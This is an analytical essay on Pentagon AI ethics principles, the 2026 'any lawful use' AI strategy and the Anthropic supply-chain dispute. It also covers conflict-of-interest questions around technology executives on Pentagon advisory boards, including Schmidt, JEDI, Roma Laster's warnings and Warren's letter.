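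The comparison with Google's list is weaker than it looks. The board's five principles run to fewer than 200 words, and the detail that impressed Defense One is mostly in the supporting document. Google's list also clearly prohibited AI for weapons, while the board's prohibited no use of AI. Google has since removed that prohibition, as All Tech Is Human's *A Vanishing Act* points out, so Defense One had good reason to distrust voluntary promises by companies.

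The article's next premise was that the Pentagon already had an office to apply the principles, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. This was an advantage over most companies. A defense law required the center's director to help develop ethical policies, and the board wanted the center to check that the Pentagon carried out the principles properly. But the center's main job was to get AI into use quickly, which gave it a reason to be lenient, and the military services controlled their own smaller projects.

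Defense One also argued that the Pentagon was starting early enough to build the principles into its work without loopholes for existing practices. That was largely true of the newer kinds of AI, which learn from data, but less true of AI in general, since the board's own document refers to 40 years of AI in the department and Maven was already under way.

The article concluded from these premises that if the Pentagon used AI dangerously, the fault would lie in not following the guidelines, because the guidelines were good. This conclusion holds only if the guidelines are worded clearly enough for someone to tell whether the Pentagon has followed them. The article quoted no critic of the draft and interviewed only one person about it, Roff, who had helped write it.

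Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, criticized the wording of the principles when the Pentagon adopted them. "I worry that the principles are a bit of an ethics-washing project," she said in the PBS report, adding that people could interpret "appropriate" in many ways. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the director of the AI center, said the principles were broad on purpose because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain soldiers. He also said the principles were helping to regain the technology industry's support.

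The supporting document has a better defense of "appropriate", taken from a US statement at arms control talks in 2016. The right amount of human judgment depends on what the weapon does, how its operator controls it and how close civilians are, which is a good reason not to fix one level for all weapons. But this doesn't justify the Pentagon keeping its reasoning about particular weapons to itself, and Crootof's proposal to publish the review standards would have answered much of Suchman's objection. Human Rights Watch (2023) later complained that the Pentagon had again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" ambiguous when it revised the directive.

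However, that revision also suggests that the principles were more than publicity. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) includes all five in the adopted wording and requires any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. It also directs officials to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements". Three years after Esper's memo, the principles had become part of the Pentagon's weapons policy, though this alone doesn't show that they changed or stopped any weapon.

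### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026. Defense One immediately reported in *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) that the ethics principles were missing. In its February report on the board's merger, Defense One went further and wrote that the Pentagon was "de-emphasizing, if not abandoning, the ethical use of AI".

The strategy itself, issued by the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, does omit the principles and never uses the word "ethical". Its section on "Responsible AI" instead rejects models with ideological "tuning" and calls for models without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials were to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not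 moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The January article got two details wrong. It named the research and engineering chief as the official in charge of the new contract terms, but Hegseth gave that job to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. It also contrasted "any lawful use" with a higher standard of "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 doesn't use the second phrase, so Defense One again described the rule as stricter than it is. The article correctly reported that the strategy had not explicitly withdrawn the existing standard.

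The contract terms restrict what companies can forbid the Pentagon to do, but the Pentagon can still set limits for itself. One official made this point to Defense One in February, saying that who would write the safeguards was a separate question. The ethics principles are a limit the Pentagon set for itself, and they are probably still formally in force, at least for weapons, because the strategy repeals neither Esper's memo nor the 2023 directive.

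The principles are policy, though, so the Pentagon could drop or suspend them without asking Congress. Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to align all existing AI guidance with his strategy, and he set up a board that can waive requirements not imposed by law. In June the president also issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to adapt their policies and contracts to speed up the use of AI, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

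"Any lawful use" also depends on who decides what is lawful. Defense One reported that the Pentagon had replaced several of its top military lawyers in 2025 and sidelined others on controversial operations. A former senior official was less worried and called policies like these "window dressing" as long as testing standards stayed high. Testing can show that a system does what its users want, but it can't settle whether their aims are right.

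That second question was at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In early February an official told Defense One that press reports had somewhat overstated the disagreement. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Later that month the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk on two separate legal grounds, and in August a California judge found one of the labels to be "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the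 other label by two votes to one, which allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

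## What questions were raised about technology executives advising the Pentagon?

The Pentagon wanted technology executives and investors on its boards because they understood products it lacked, which in many cases their own companies could supply. Advice to buy more AI or move to the cloud may therefore be sound and still be worth a great deal of money to the person giving it. Advisers also visit bases, see what the staff lack and hear about plans that competitors don't. By 2019 the Pentagon's information technology budget was $38 billion a year, according to *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019).

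### The rules for part-time advisers

As special government employees, board members must report their financial interests and sign a statement disqualifying themselves from "particular matters" that may affect those interests. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022), a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that an adviser who takes part "personally and substantially" in such a matter risks up to five years in prison or a civil fine, then up to $110,107 for each violation.

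A Google director would therefore have to step back if the board discussed a Google contract. But the rule is weak for most of what advisory boards discuss, which is much broader. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) shows how narrowly a Pentagon ethics lawyer could read it. In April 2018 a Navy official, Victor Gavin, asked the lawyer whether he could attend a meeting on the strategy for JEDI, the planned cloud contract. He had recused himself from matters involving Amazon, a likely bidder, and had accepted a job there, which he didn't mention to the lawyer. The lawyer told him he could go, because the meeting did not concern a particular matter such as a contract. By that reasoning, an adviser who owned part of a cloud company could probably recommend cloud computing in general.

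Secrecy is another weakness. Senior officials file public financial reports, but special government employees file confidential ones, according to The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs*. Outsiders therefore can't tell when an adviser should have stepped back, or whether the adviser did. Warren has proposed a law that would require agencies to publish advisers' recusals and would hold special government employees to the same ethics laws as other federal staff. She has also objected that those who serve for less than 60 days are exempt from the usual one-year ban on contacting their former agency about official matters, Common Dreams reported.

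### Roma Laster's warnings

Roma Laster, a former Marine and military police officer, was responsible for enforcing these rules as the board's designated federal officer, a Pentagon employee who was supposed to see that members obeyed the law and behaved ethically. In August 2019 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, and Fortune jointly published the investigation by Bandler and colleagues, which describes how large technology companies gained influence in the Pentagon. It covers Laster's disputes over Bezos and Schmidt, and much of the rest concerns JEDI.

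A year after Carter announced Bezos as a member, Bezos had still not completed the background check for a security clearance. On August 8, 2017, Laster warned Mattis's chief of staff that several employees had nevertheless arranged for Mattis to swear Bezos in at Amazon's headquarters. Officials canceled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Amazon said it had provided everything requested and had understood that Bezos didn't need a clearance.

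Bezos never joined the board, though some people in the Pentagon thought he had. In April 2017 Sally Donnelly, a senior adviser to Mattis who had consulted for Amazon, listed Bezos's service on the board among her reasons for the two men to meet. That October an ethics lawyer confirmed that Bezos was not a member, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. The lawyer therefore thought a private meeting would raise no problem under the advisory committee law. Bezos and Mattis had dinner in January 2018.

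Laster's dispute with Schmidt was about access. Three people told Bandler and colleagues that Mattis let Schmidt and the board travel anywhere and talk to anyone in the department on all but the most secret programs. Three members worked directly or indirectly for Google and two for United Technologies, a large defense contractor, so Laster asked how to apply Mattis's order without giving those companies an unfair advantage. She later alleged in a grievance that Schmidt threatened to complain to Mattis, and that her boss told her never to speak to Schmidt again. Her boss allegedly explained that Schmidt was a billionaire who "would never accept pushback, warnings or limits".

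The Pentagon removed Laster from the board's staff in November 2017, though she kept a job in the department. She filed a grievance, which failed. A former official said she lost the post "because she insisted on them following the rules". A supporter of Silicon Valley called the episode a typical case of bureaucrats using rules to slow down change.

The Pentagon replied that Schmidt's privileges were "no more and no less" than under Carter. Mattis's former press secretary, Dana White, said that all members had full access to the department and that Mattis had insisted on it. Both denied that Schmidt got special treatment, but their statements confirm that executives of companies selling to the Pentagon had unusually wide access to it. Schmidt declined to be interviewed, so the account of the threat comes only from Laster's side.

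Laster also recorded a more ordinary incident as a "point of concern". At a briefing on a data project, Schmidt asked which company provided the cloud service, and when the briefer said Amazon, he asked whether they had considered others. Schmidt was also chairman of a company that competed with Amazon for cloud customers, though any board chairman might reasonably ask the same thing.

The article's most serious suggestion concerns Project Maven. In 2016 Schmidt visited Creech Air Force Base in Nevada and saw dozens of people watching drone video. One visitor remarked that software could do most of this work better. Just over a year later, Google won a $17 million subcontract to help develop such software. A person close to the board said Schmidt did not know about his company's role, and Google declined to comment on the record. Bandler and colleagues offer no evidence that he passed on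 what he had seen or helped Google win the work. The visit gave him knowledge that Google's competitors could not easily get, though this is a less serious charge than steering a contract to Google.

Schmidt also gave Mattis a more alarming picture of Chinese AI than he gave the public. At a private lunch in June 2017, according to three people, he said that Google's lead over China had shrunk from five years to six months and that Mattis needed to take "decisive action now". Five months later, he told the CNAS conference that he assumed the American lead would last another five years. The statements may be compatible, since one company's lead isn't the same as a country's, but Schmidt gave the more urgent one to a customer.

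### The JEDI investigation

The board was connected to the origins of JEDI through its staff as well as its recommendations. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the board's executive director traveled with Mattis to Amazon, Google and Apple in August 2017 and wrote the briefing notes for the visits. The executives who met Mattis at Google included Milo Medin, who had defended shared data storage at the board's April meeting. At the end of the trip, Mattis told the executive director that "we have to get the Department to the cloud". The director then asked the head of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team of engineers from technology companies, to help with a memo. That team later led the early work on JEDI.

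The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen probably had little persuading left to do when he told Mattis near the end of the trip, "You'd be stupid not to." An aide had already described Mattis as "99.9% there" after the earlier stop at Amazon, although Bandler and colleagues suggest that Andreessen's remark was what finally persuaded him.

The Pentagon wanted to give the whole ten-year JEDI contract to a single company. Rivals complained that only Amazon could meet the requirements. The inspector general's staff conducted more than 80 interviews and concluded in April 2020 that both the requirements and the choice of a single supplier were reasonable. They found violations by two officials:

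- Deap Ubhi, a former Amazon employee in the Defense Digital Service, worked on JEDI while negotiating to return to Amazon and lied about it three times.
- Stacy Cummings, a senior purchasing official, joined discussions of the contract while she owned Microsoft shares worth between $15,001 and $50,000.

The report concluded that neither affected the award. It did not substantiate the allegations against Mattis, Donnelly and three others, and found that Mattis had met Amazon's competitors on similar terms. The White House's claim of privilege prevented a full review of President Trump's possible influence.

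Cummings had declared her shares, but disclosure alone didn't keep her out of the discussions. Her case also shows that the rules are uneven, since a modest holding made it improper for her to discuss one contract, while board members with far larger stakes could advise on the whole department's direction.

The report doesn't settle Laster's complaints, because none of the seven people investigated for misconduct was a board member. Schmidt's company, Google, dropped out of the bidding for the JEDI contract, and Microsoft won it over Bezos's company, Amazon, in October 2019.

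Some lawmakers still dispute the findings on Donnelly. The Intercept (2021) reported that two Republicans had criticized the inspector general for not examining when she received a payment from the sale of her consulting firm, which had worked for Amazon. In a letter demanding the full case file, Senator Charles Grassley (2025) cited work orders indicating that Amazon kept using the firm into 2018. He also described an email in which an Amazon executive sent Donnelly sales material hours before the dinner with Bezos. Donnelly's lawyer had told ProPublica that she "always adhered to all ethical and legal obligations". Grassley's records are a good reason to reopen that part of the inquiry, but they concern Mattis's office, not the board.

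### Warren's letter

Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a separate body that Congress created. In October 2022, CNBC and Protocol published articles on his investments during his government service. Javers (2022), in *Sen. Warren presses Defense Secretary about ex-Google CEO Schmidt's potential conflicts*, reports that on December 13 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin about the investments. She gave the letter first to CNBC, whose reporter had written one of the articles, according to Javers.

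The letter discusses the two panels together, but most of its new material is about the commission. The commission had recommended doubling federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year, while Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, backed a company that won contracts from a Pentagon research agency while he chaired the commission. He had also personally invested in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI.

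On the Defense Innovation Board, Warren mainly repeated ProPublica's findings about Maven and Schmidt's travel privileges. She added that companies backed by Innovation Endeavors had won federal contracts while he chaired the two panels. Innovation Endeavors had invested in Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million. Chris Lynch founded Rebellion after leaving the Pentagon, where he had led the Defense Digital Service during its work on JEDI. Bandler and colleagues noted in passing that Schmidt was on Rebellion's board by August 2019. He was therefore a director of a start-up that wanted to sell AI to the military while the panel he chaired was writing ethical principles for military AI.

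Warren saw a "clear conflict of interest" in Schmidt's work for the commission, because its recommendations could direct money to him and his business partners. But her letter doesn't identify a particular matter in which he broke the law on either panel, and she acknowledged that he had disclosed the Beacon investment to the government. She directed much of her criticism at the Pentagon, which she thought might not have enforced the rules properly. She asked Austin ten questions, including whether Schmidt had received any waivers, whether the department knew about Innovation Endeavors' investments, and whether it had ever made an adviser step back.

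### Defense One and Schmidt's ties to Google

In its November 2017 article on China, Defense One identified Schmidt as both the board's chairman and the executive chairman of Google's parent company, and referred to him three more times as "the Google leader". It did not ask whether the two jobs conflicted, even when he called for more government money for research. The Pentagon removed Laster from the board's staff that month, but the public didn't learn of it until 2019.

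Defense One's January 2019 article on AI ethics left out Schmidt's advisory role at Alphabet. The role was easy to discover, since the chairman of a House committee had mentioned it when introducing Schmidt at a public hearing in April 2018, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. The principles were partly a way to win back companies like Google, so readers had good reason to want to know that the head of the panel writing them still advised Google's parent company.

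A search found no Defense One article on Laster, though one may exist. In 2018 The Intercept's *Former Obama Officials Help Silicon Valley Pitch the Pentagon* called Defense One an "industry-friendly publication". It used the phrase in describing a Defense One summit where Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who had launched Maven, attacked the Google employees who opposed it. Work was by then at WestExec Advisors, a consultancy that helped technology companies sell to the government. The Intercept didn't argue for its description, and one speaker at one event is poor evidence for it. Defense One does report on conflicts of interest. In June, Defense One (2026) covered Warren's demand that a nominee for a Pentagon post deal with his conflicts, and asked the defense contractor Raytheon for comment.

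### The 2021 dispute over advisory boards

In its opinion pages, Defense One gave more attention to whether advisers were useful than to what they might gain. In January 2021 the new Biden administration delayed several of Trump's last-minute appointments to defense boards. Blank, Felter and Shah welcomed this in Defense One, complaining that some boards had become "moribund resting grounds for political apparatchiks". They praised the Defense Innovation Board as an exception. The department should leave small improvements to consulting firms, they argued, and ask its boards for ideas that would make it ten times better. They proposed this mix of members:

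- One-third would be insiders who knew the department's processes and politics.
- One-sixth would be "crazy" insiders, rebels who had struggled to get a hearing for their ideas.
- One-third would be "crazy" outsiders with new insights from the past two years.
- One-sixth would be well-known outsiders who could provide historical context and political cover.

The article doesn't mention conflicts of interest, although outsiders with the newest insights into AI or drones are likely to be building or financing these technologies. Using consultants for routine advice wouldn't avoid these conflicts either, as the dispute over Donnelly's firm shows.

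On January 30 Austin halted all of the Pentagon's advisory boards and ordered a review. He dismissed the members of about 40 boards because of concerns about appointments made late in the Trump administration, according to Defense News' *Bloomberg led panel meets to advise Pentagon on capital and innovation* (2022). Schmidt had left four months earlier, so the dismissals were not a response to the complaints about him.

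Niewood replied to Blank and his co-authors in Defense One during the review. He argued that stealth aircraft, GPS and other breakthroughs had come from bringing together people who knew the military's needs and people who knew the limits of technology, not from "crazy outsiders". He said his Air Force board had often assessed supposedly revolutionary ideas, that most proved physically impossible, impractical or of little use, and that rejecting them was itself a service. Niewood had his own professional interest as a vice president at MITRE, which runs federally funded research centers of the kind he praised.

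His account of how boards work is more convincing than that of Blank and his co-authors, because he described what one board had done and they mostly described what boards might do. Weinbaum, Myers and Shelton partly supported him in *Reimagining Defense Advisory Boards* (2022). After 16 interviews with current and former officials, they concluded that boards do best with a specific problem that the secretary cares about and the department can't solve alone.

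Niewood also wanted the Pentagon to approve members in weeks instead of many months, and Weinbaum and colleagues recommended reducing administrative hurdles. Warren's proposals, however, would add obligations. Officials could meet both aims by doing financial and security checks faster without skipping any, but Laster's experience suggests that people in a hurry may try to skip them.

The board did not meet again until October 2022, when Michael Bloomberg became chair. The Pentagon had again chosen the head of a large company, this time the founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP.

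### The successor board and its investors

In early 2026, the Pentagon merged the Defense Innovation Board with the Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. Defense One reported a former senior official's complaint that the new board's members were all white and mostly men, which the official thought would hurt its credibility with the public. Defense One also asked whether the board would meet in public, as the innovation board had, or in private, like the science board. A Pentagon spokesperson didn't respond.

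The Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter*, filed on February 25, still requires open meetings, with exceptions, but the Pentagon closed the board's meetings in May and July. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) says the July session would cover classified information about a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. Members were also due to vote on their findings at that session, whereas the old Defense Innovation Board had voted in public. Another department notice closed all three days of the May meeting. Secrecy is easy to justify for a missile range. The board's next announced subject, faster and more secure software delivery, will be a better test of its openness, since the old board did much of its software work in public. Searches found no notice of an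 open meeting.

Under the charter, outside members are still unpaid special government employees, and the board still may not advise on individual purchases. The second safeguard protects against an adviser influencing a specific contract, but it also directs the board towards broad questions, where conflict-of-interest law is weakest.

The Department of War's official list of the board's 33 members includes the investor Shaun Maguire. It gives military ranks and doctorates but no employers or investments, so readers can't tell from it which members might profit from the board's advice. Such ties aren't limited to investors, since the chairman, Milan Nikolich, works at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the Pentagon.

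Hegseth also appointed Andreessen to the Defense Policy Board, a separate 13-member panel that advises on strategy and the shape of the armed forces. Carter had kept military strategy off the innovation board's agenda. Andreessen's firm has stakes in several defense companies, including the drone makers Skydio and Shield AI. Another is Anduril, which received a $20 billion agreement from the Army in March, The Next Web reported. The article stressed that nothing suggested wrongdoing by Andreessen.

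Supporters of such appointments argue that the Pentagon spent decades buying overpriced equipment from a few contractors while start-ups moved ahead in drones and AI, and that the people who financed those start-ups know how to catch up. They may well be right, but The Next Web pointed out that an investor in those start-ups would make the same argument. Andreessen may have little left to advise on if he recuses himself whenever his companies could benefit. If the board's subjects are too general to require recusal, the public will depend on his own judgment and a confidential financial form.
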